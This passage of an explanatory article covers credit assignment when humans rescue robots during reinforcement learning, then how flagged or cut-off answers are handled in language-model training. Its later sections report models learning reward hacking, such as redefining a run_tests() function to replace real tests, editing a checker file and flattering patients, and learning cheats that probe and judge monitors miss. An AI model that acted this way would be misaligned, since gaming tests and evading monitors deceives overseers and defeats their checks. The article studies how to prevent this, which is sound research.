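| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% and 25.2% |
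| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% and 23.8% |

The pouring result comes from 10 test episodes per method, so the difference is only four episodes. The backpack result is stronger because it comes from 30 episodes.

### Where to put the penalty

A penalty can reduce the credit that a mistake receives from a rescue, but the program has to decide which step to penalise. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, used an early rule on a simulated car that had to turn left across traffic or steer through congestion. They kept the car's steps and the person's steps in one buffer and changed the reward only at the start of a takeover:

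shaped reward = task reward − 10, if the person controls this step but not the previous one

The penalty is the same as for a collision, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 10. Wu and colleagues don't penalise the person's later steps, because the person's driving leads to those situations and the car shouldn't learn to avoid them.

However, the person is already controlling the robot on the step that receives the penalty. The rule is meant to mark the situation as bad, but the penalty is recorded against the person's first correction. Under this rule, freeing the jammed peg would have a target of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, while tilting it would receive no direct penalty. The mistake would be penalized only if the critic extended the penalty to the robot's own moves in the jammed state.

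The training method limits the damage because, on human-controlled steps, the policy learns to imitate the person without using the critic. But the method replays a correction more often when the critic gives it a higher value than the robot's action, so a penalised first correction could be replayed less often than it should be.

RLIF penalises only the robot's last step before a person takes over. The penalty in *Res-HIL* covers the last three steps. It is λ = 0.05 for the last step and is multiplied by ρ = 0.6 for each step further back. Suppose the robot reaches the hole, holds the peg steady and then tilts it, each in one step, and the person takes over immediately. RLIF would penalise the tilt alone, while *Res-HIL* would deduct 0.05 for the tilt, 0.03 for holding the peg steady and 0.018 for reaching the hole.

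| Rule | Reach | Hold steady | Tilt | Person frees the peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the takeover | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Robot's last step | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Fading over three steps | −0.018 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0 |

If the operator reacts immediately, penalising only the last step is the most accurate of these rules, because the fading penalty also applies to two good steps. But the robot in *Res-HIL* takes seven steps per second, so the fading penalty's three steps cover less than half a second. If the operator takes a full second to react, both rules miss the tilt and penalise what the robot did after the peg jammed.

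Averaging over many episodes corrects some of this. If holding the peg steady precedes a takeover in only one episode out of ten, its average penalty is a tenth of the amount in the table, while a mistake that always leads to a takeover keeps its full penalty. Averaging helps less early in training, when almost every episode contains a takeover.

*Res-HIL* describes Sirius, an earlier imitation method that gives zero weight to a fixed number of steps before each human takeover. The robot doesn't copy those steps, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either.

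### Why the penalties need a limit

*Res-HIL* applies its penalty only before the first two takeovers of an episode. The reward is 10 for success and −2 for failure, and each deduction is 0.05. The limit matters because discounting shrinks the value of a distant success. With a discount factor of 0.97, a success 100 steps away is worth 10 × 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.48. If the person takes over every tenth step, the penalties add up to about 0.28 after discounting, more than half the value of succeeding. Limiting them to the first two takeovers reduces the total to 0.13. With a larger penalty and no limit, an episode that ended in success could have a negative value.

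The limit also leaves some mistakes unpunished. In one task, the robot must route a cable around an obstacle and then plug it in. If the person takes over twice during the routing, mistakes with the plug carry no penalty in that episode. As the robot gets better at routing, the first two takeovers will tend to come later, and the penalty will start to apply to mistakes with the plug. Until then, the same mistake may be penalised in one episode and not in another.

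The researchers tested the method without the penalty on the easiest task, putting a peg in a hole. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot was at 92% when they stopped training after 30 minutes, and it had needed help throughout. Removing the imitation of human corrections lowered success far more, to 20%.

The small penalty in *Res-HIL* probably made so much difference because it helped the critic tell mistakes from good moves, not because it removed the bias. A mistake that adds one step, 100 steps before success, lowers the value by only 3% of 0.48, or about 0.014, which a critic that is still learning could easily miss. Subtracting 0.05 for the mistake more than quadruples the gap between the mistake and a good move. But if the robot can't recover by itself, the mistake's unaided value is 0, and lowering its value that far would take a penalty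 of about 0.46.

The complete *Res-HIL* method reached between 88% and 100% success on five tasks. HIL-SERL did about as well on the two peg tasks but never completed the cable task with either of two camera arrangements. This comparison is weak evidence of the penalty's effect, because *Res-HIL* starts from a policy already trained on 20 demonstrations and trains only a second network that adjusts that policy's actions.

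### Letting a progress estimate choose the steps

A fixed number of steps will be too short for some mistakes and too long for others. Liu and colleagues instead train a network to estimate how far the task has progressed. It learns from 20 successful demonstrations, which are assumed to progress steadily, so the midpoint of each counts as 0.5. In a rescued episode, the faulty segment starts where estimated progress is about to drop by more than a set margin. It ends when estimated progress has risen for several steps in a row, or at the takeover if that comes first.

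For steps in this segment, the program lowers the critic's target:

corrected target = usual target − w × max(Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action), 0)

Both Q-values are for the state where the person took over. The weight w is 1 at the end of the segment and shrinks exponentially towards its start. Suppose the critic's Q-value is 0.8 for the robot's action and 0.5 for the person's, and w is 0.14 at the start and 0.37 in the middle. The corrections are then about 0.04 at the start, 0.11 in the middle and 0.3 at the end.

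The correction applies only when the critic ranks the robot's action above the person's. In the peg example, the critic wrongly valued pressing harder at 0.8, but this was still below the 0.9 it gave the person's move, so the correction is 0 and tilting keeps its inflated target of 0.72. The method also assumes that the person's action is better than the robot's. In the study with eight participants, between 30% and 48% of the participants' corrections were no better than the robot's action, and in those cases the critic could be right to rank the robot's action higher.

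On five real tasks, the method raised the average success rate from HIL-SERL's 58.0% to 82.5% and shortened training from 81 to 63 minutes. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. Liu and colleagues also train the policy to move towards the person's action and away from the one that prompted the takeover, which may account for part of the improvement.

### When the operator should hold back

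The timing of interventions determines which failures the robot ever gets to see. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in after every small mistake slowed learning and made the policy depend on help. They wrote a protocol for their operators:

1. Control the robot completely for the first three to five episodes and finish the task each time.
2. If the robot later goes badly off course, leave it alone until the episode times out.
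3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, where the deviation first began.
4. After five failed episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

They developed these rules from experience, not from a controlled comparison, and admit that operators can't follow them exactly. But the rules suit the problem of misplaced credit. When operators leave the robot alone, the training data includes failures that nobody rescued. If the peg stays jammed until time runs out, the critic can learn from the actual result of pressing harder. Stepping in earlier the next time replaces the mistake with a better action, so the mistake gets no credit for the later success.

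*Res-HIL* gives operators nearly the opposite rule. They step in when the robot's motion is likely to cause failure, damage or an unrecoverable departure from the task, and they return control as soon as the robot can recover. This protects equipment and saves time, but the training data then lacks the failures that the other protocol deliberately records. Letting a robot fail makes sense only when the failure is harmless, as when a gripper wanders away from a bin lid, and would be much harder to justify if the robot might break what it is holding.

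The operator's skill matters as well as their timing. Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled and an unskilled operator at pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps per successful episode, and the unskilled operator needed 125. The method Zhao and colleagues propose imitates people closely where people act consistently and relies more on the critic elsewhere. It averaged about 74% success late in training, with similar results for both operators. HG-DAgger, which only imitates, averaged 63%, and the lower end of its range was 40%. Because there was only one training run per operator, the comparison is only a rough indication of how much skill matters.

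### A learned trigger

*UniIntervene* replaces most of the operator's decisions with an automatic trigger. A network estimates the value V of the current situation on a scale that rises towards 1 as the task nears completion. The program then compares recent progress with an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

risk = (1 − V) × sum over the last 8 steps of 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − gain in V on that step)

Here i is the number of steps before the latest one. A logistic function converts the risk into a score between 0 and 1, and the trigger fires at 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 0.

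Suppose V has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps. Each step falls short by 0.005 and the weights add up to 5.7, so the risk is 0.7 × 5.7 × 0.005, or about 0.02, and the trigger fires. If V had instead been rising by 0.02 per step, the risk would be about −0.06, and a sudden drop of 0.03 at the end would still leave the risk below 0. The trigger therefore doesn't fire when steady progress is briefly interrupted, such as when the robot lets go of an object to grasp it again.

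A network predicts the risk, and the program also trains it on examples that simple rules have labelled as declines, plateaus or sudden drops. When the trigger fires, the program looks up a similar past failure and steers the robot towards a better situation that it reached later in that episode.

On five real tasks, *UniIntervene* raised average success from HIL-SERL's 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. In a test on two of the tasks, removing the tracking of value over time lowered success from 95% to 85% and raised human control from 11.1% to 16.9% of steps. However, the trigger can fire too early or too late if its value estimates are poor.

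Automatic rescues create the same credit problem as human ones. The program adds them to the replay buffer, and a success after a rescue can make the mistake before it look good. Automatic rescues also make it harder to tell how much the robot can do alone.

*UniIntervene++*, the successor, addresses the last problem by regularly withholding automatic help. During each of these probes, the robot controls itself for a set number of steps. It passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Probes get longer after several consecutive passes and shorter after a serious deviation or a safety stop. As in the cart trial, withholding help provides evidence that assisted runs can't provide, but here each test is short and harm is less likely.

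A separate program chooses between the robot's policy and two automatic helpers, and receives a penalty each time it calls a helper. The penalty affects only this choice. The robot's policy learns from the ordinary task reward, so the penalty doesn't correct the credit that the robot's mistakes receive. On a ring-moving task, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate when tested alone rose from 0 to 88%. The researchers didn't test the system without the probes, so it isn't clear how much they contributed to this shift.

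### Success with help and without it

Suppose a robot completes 20 training episodes. It succeeds alone in 8, succeeds with help in 9 and fails in 3. If helped episodes count as successes, its success rate is 85%. Excluding the helped episodes gives 8 out of 11, or 73%. Zhao and colleagues count a training episode as a success only if nobody helped at any point, which gives 8 out of 20, or 40%.

Like the composite strategy in drug trials, this strict measure can underestimate the robot's success rate. If 4 of the 9 helped episodes would have succeeded anyway, the unaided success rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Testing the policy in separate episodes without help measures this rate directly. *Res-HIL* does this from the same 50 starting positions for every method. *UniIntervene* uses 20 test episodes per task, so the difference between 90% and 95% is one episode.

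The test also has to define success correctly. In one *Res-HIL* task, the robot had to fit a lid by inserting one edge before the other. HIL-SERL scored 84% under this rule. It would have scored 100% if the researchers had also counted episodes in which it pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts.

The share of steps under human control is harder to interpret. It can fall because the robot has improved, because the operator has become more patient or because another program has taken over the rescues. With *UniIntervene++*, people controlled 0.77% of training steps, but people and automatic helpers together controlled 56.04%. The first figure measures the human work in training, and the second measures how much of the training data came from something other than the robot's policy.

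Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. On a whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL reached 85% success in both the *UniIntervene* and *UniIntervene++* experiments, but people controlled 30.5% of the training steps in the earlier experiment and 63.1% in the later one.

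## Flagged and cut-off answers in language-model training

A person who corrects a robot changes what happens during the task, whereas developers who train a language model usually intervene in the training record after the model has finished its answer. If a program called a monitor flags the answer as cheating, the developers keep it, drop it or lower its reward. A length limit applies earlier and cuts the answer off before the model has finished. Both the flag and the cutoff are often automatic, so nobody examines the individual answer first.

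Cheating here means reward hacking, or getting the reward without doing the task. For example, a model that writes programs might rewrite the tests its program has to pass. Such an answer, like a rescued run in the cart trial, is recorded as a success that the agent did not achieve.

### Scoring an answer against its group

A common training method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, give the formula:

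advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Every word of the answer gets the same advantage. The examples below leave out the division, which rescales all the advantages in a group but doesn't change their signs.

Suppose a group contains a cheat and an honest success, which both earn 1, and two failures, which earn 0. The monitor flags the cheat.

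| Treatment of the cheat | Cheat | Honest success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its reward of 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Drop it | none | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Set its reward to 0 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Set its reward to −1 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |

If the developers keep the cheat, the model learns to cheat as much as to solve the problem. Dropping the cheat lowers the group's average to 1/3, which helps the honest answer but neither encourages nor discourages cheating. Setting the cheat's reward to 0 treats it as a failure and makes it less likely. This penalty of 1 equals what the cheat gained if the model would otherwise have failed. A reward of −1 discourages cheating more strongly, but it makes the failures' reward equal to the group's average, so training no longer discourages them.

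If the monitor misses the cheat, both successes get +0.50 under every rule. If it also flags the honest answer by mistake, dropping that answer raises the cheat to +0.67, while setting the honest answer's reward to 0 raises the cheat to +0.75 and lowers the honest answer to −0.25. If the monitor flags both successes, dropping them or setting them to 0 leaves only equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group. Setting both to −1 gives each success −0.50 and each failure +0.50, which teaches the model to fail.

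### A test that the model can rewrite

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared dropping and penalising on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model had to solve 992 medium and hard programming problems from Leetcode. It received a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for a correctly formatted answer. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests.

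Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Trained without a monitor, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps and ended up cheating in 79% of test answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

The researchers trained the model three times with each combination of monitor and treatment. The penalty was 3, the same size as the reward for passing. With a perfect monitor, penalising flagged answers kept cheating at about 0%, and dropping them kept it at 0.9%. Both treatments also produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not fully explain.

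Cheating rose slightly when flagged answers were dropped from training, even though no cheat was used in an update. The monitor flagged only answers that failed the real tests, so an answer that solved the problem and also replaced the tests kept its full reward. The model therefore kept learning to replace the tests. A penalty trains the model directly against cheating, which seems to have limited this behavior.

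The difference between penalising and dropping flagged answers grew with imperfect monitors. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. None of the three runs learned to cheat when the researchers penalised the answers it flagged, but one did when they dropped them. Another monitor, a language model acting as a judge, was right only about half the time during training. Penalising still gave some protection, while two of the three runs with dropping learned to cheat. The judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheats, so most of its errors must have been false alarms. These made the model worse at programming than it was with the probe or the perfect monitor.

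False alarms do less harm when flagged answers are dropped from training than when they are penalised. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Wrongly dropping a good answer only shrinks the training data, whereas wrongly penalising one trains the model to avoid good work. But dropping can fail badly when the monitor flags more than half of the answers, because few honest successes remain and the cheats that the monitor misses dominate the update.

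### How large the penalty has to be

In one run with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the penalty failed. A cheat that the monitor missed earned 3.5, and one that it caught earned 0.5, so the average was

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

Cheating earned more on average than the 0.5 for a wrong answer, so the training favoured cheating over honest failure. By about step 100, a fifth of the answers were cheats, and the model went on to cheat at a high rate. For cheating to earn the same as failing, the penalty would have to be 3/0.9, or about 3.33, because the penalties on caught cheats have to offset the rewards for missed ones. *Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4, which lowers the average reward for cheating to −0.1 but also takes more reward from each honest answer flagged by mistake.

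Whether cheating pays also depends on how often honest work succeeds. If the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of honest attempts, right or wrong, an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth

0.5 + 3p − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3p

For a success rate of 35%, this gives 1.25, which *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares with 0.8 for cheating. The two are equal at a success rate of 20%, which is about where the model started. On harder problems, cheating earns more reward on average even with this monitor. With a 70% accurate monitor and the same penalty, an honest attempt would have to succeed 60% of the time to match cheating.

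### Ten runs instead of three

The 2026 study repeated each experiment ten times, trained for twice as many steps on the programming task and added two other tasks. Its results are less favourable to penalties. When the monitor was a probe or a judge, the model learned to cheat in most runs despite a penalty. Simulated monitors that made random errors did at least as well, even when they were less accurate. The model learned to write cheats that the real monitors missed, so Wong and colleagues recommend dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them when the monitor is a probe.

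Penalties ranged from half to twice the reward for passing. Small or rare penalties did not stop the cheating at all. Larger ones suppressed it better, but when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had the highest weight, the model collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Fewer runs learned to cheat on easier problems, even without a monitor. The model could solve these problems 49% of the time at the start, and 60% of runs learned to cheat, compared with 100% on the standard set. This may be because more honest successes raise the group average, which reduces the reward a cheat gets relative to that average. In a group of 16 answers with one cheat and three honest successes, the average is 0.25 and the cheat gets +0.75. With eight honest successes, the average is 0.56 and the cheat gets +0.44.

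In a second task, the model answered patients' questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. It received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The original probe did not reduce this flattery. The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold, which in a separate test raised the share of cheats it caught from 18% to 75% and its false alarm rate from 10% to 48%. They also used easier questions and dropped the flagged answers. Flattery fell by 22.4 points compared with no monitor, and medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. At this threshold, penalizing flagged answers instead of dropping them would probably have done much more harm, since nearly half of the good answers would have received the penalty.

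### Deleting cheats before the model copies them

Dropping answers works differently when the model is learning to imitate a fixed set of them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a number puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the file that checks its solution. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats.

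The researchers first trained models to imitate these solutions, which included cheats, and then used reinforcement learning with the loophole open. Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it imitated the solutions first, it cheated in 96% of its final test answers. When the researchers deleted the cheats before the imitation stage, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any treatment they tried.

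Deletion was enough here because the model rarely produced a cheat that reinforcement learning could reward. Deletion can still skew the sample, as it did with interrupted episodes. The stronger model tended to cheat when it couldn't find a solution, so the deleted cases were probably harder than average. But only 1.2% of cases were deleted, so the effect on the rest would be small.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 during reinforcement learning, without deleting the cheats first. All three brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. A small penalty can work once the model often succeeds honestly, because each answer's reward is compared with the average for its group. With a penalty of 0.25, a cheat still earns 0.75, while an honest success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. In a group with one cheat, one honest success and two failures, the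 cheat's reward is 0.31 above average, so training would reinforce it. If the other three answers are all honest successes, the cheat's reward is 0.19 below average, so training would discourage it. The researchers tested only one model, and cheating was easy to detect because in this puzzle it always requires changing a file.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

A filter can remove every answer that cheats and still leave the reasoning that leads to cheating. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, which the model could pass only by writing a special case for it. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and the model wrote one in 28% of its answers.

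The researchers then selected only honest solutions, removed any remaining cheats and checked the result by hand. They trained the model on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems from the same source, the model cheated more than before training, even though every training example ended honestly. When they trained it on honest solutions with the original prompt left in, it cheated less.

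Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect tests but decided to write the correct logic first. The model had these thoughts in response to an instruction in the prompt, but training without that prompt taught it to have them without being instructed.

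The effect varied by model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same answers. But in every model tested, removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in. Azarbal and colleagues trained models by imitation on a small dataset in one kind of programming task, and they consider it almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models cheat today. They didn't report training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would show more directly how much the reasoning matters.

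The result shows that correct outcome labels aren't always enough. GRPO has a similar weakness because it gives every word of an honest success the same positive advantage, including any reasoning about cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, deleting the cheats may have worked better because no prompt had encouraged the stronger model to reason about cheating.

### Answers that run out of space

Developers limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer to save computing time. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it gives its final answer, and the training program then usually marks the answer wrong. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of the answers early in training. The share fell quickly as the model learned to write shorter answers.

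An unfinished answer is a real failure if the same length limit will apply when people use the model. If the developers will later allow longer answers, a cut-off answer is more like a truncated episode. GRPO has no value estimates to bootstrap from, so the developers then have to choose between counting the answer as a failure, ignoring it and using some other penalty.

Yu and colleagues tried all three while training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. They worried that penalising every cut-off answer would punish sound reasoning for being long. When they ignored cut-off answers, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%, and training became more stable.

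They then introduced a penalty that grows with length. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens have no penalty, and the limit is 20,480. Between the two,

penalty = (length − 16,384) / 4,096

An answer of 17,408 tokens loses 0.25, one of 18,432 loses 0.5, and one at the limit loses 1. A correct answer therefore earns 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at the limit, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. If the program marks a cut-off answer wrong and also applies the full penalty, the reward still drops by 2 at the limit, from 0 to −2 instead of from 1 to −1. But the model now gains from shortening its answers before they reach that point.

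Adding this penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their changes one after another, and an earlier change had already raised the score from 36% to 38%, so the three-point gain measures the penalty's effect when combined with the earlier changes. The competition has only 30 problems, so three points is about one more problem solved.

### When ignoring cut-off answers makes them more common

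Newer results show that ignoring cut-off answers during training can remove the incentive to finish. Suppose a group contains one correct answer with a reward of 1, one finished but incorrect answer with a reward of 0, and two cut-off answers.

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Success | Finished failure | Each cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them before averaging | +0.50 | −0.50 | none |
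| Count them as 0 in the average only | +0.75 | −0.25 | none |
| Treat them as failures throughout | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the program drops the cut-off answers before averaging, the advantages of the two finished answers add up to zero, so the update doesn't favour finishing. If it includes the cut-off answers in the average, the finished answers have a total advantage of +0.50, which encourages the model to finish even though it never trains on the cut-off answers directly.

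Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found the same problem in PPO, where a critic's estimate replaces the group average. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they dropped cut-off answers from both the policy's and the critic's updates, the rewards of finished answers improved, but the share of cut-off answers rose towards 100%. When they dropped nothing, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Dropping cut-off answers only from the policy's updates gave the best and most stable results of the three, although the reward still fell sharply near step 160.

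They prove that, with an accurate critic, dropping cut-off answers from both updates maximises the average reward among finished answers. For example, a policy that finishes 10% of its answers with an average reward of 0.8 would score higher on this measure than one that finishes 90% with an average of 0.5. If unfinished answers earn nothing, the first policy's average over all answers is 0.08 and the second's is 0.45. Deleting interrupted episodes causes the same error, but here the model can increase the number of deleted cases by writing longer answers.

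*Cliff* (2026) shows that GRPO favours longer answers exactly when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. Suppose a correct answer has 8,000 tokens, a finished wrong answer has 6,000 and a cut-off answer has 20,000. If the program counts the cut-off answer as wrong, the incorrect answers average 13,000 tokens and the model learns to write less. If it drops the cut-off answer, the only incorrect answer left has 6,000 tokens and the model learns to write more. *Cliff* also reports that its own training method, which bases rewards on the first mistake in an answer, was stable only when overlong answers counted as entirely wrong.

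Dropping long answers can also discourage length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes GFPO, a method that trains on only the shorter answers in each group to keep the model's answers from growing longer. GFPO can drop correct long answers that would have encouraged length. Dropping cut-off answers can have the opposite effect because it mostly removes failures that would have discouraged length.

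The full *EasyPPO* method drops cut-off answers only from the policy's updates and makes two other changes to stabilise the critic. The table shows the best test scores from one training run per method and task.

| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, nothing dropped | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, cut-offs dropped from policy updates | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
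| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

On mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that dropping cut-off answers from the policy's updates gave a lower score than keeping them, and the run that dropped them later collapsed. They trained on the same problems as *DAPO*, where ignoring cut-off answers had helped, but with a different model, a critic and a much shorter limit of 8,192 tokens. On the programming task, PPO that dropped cut-off answers collapsed in two of three runs, while EasyPPO collapsed in none of its three. The benefit of ignoring cut-off answers therefore seems to depend on how the rest of the training method estimates the value of an answer.
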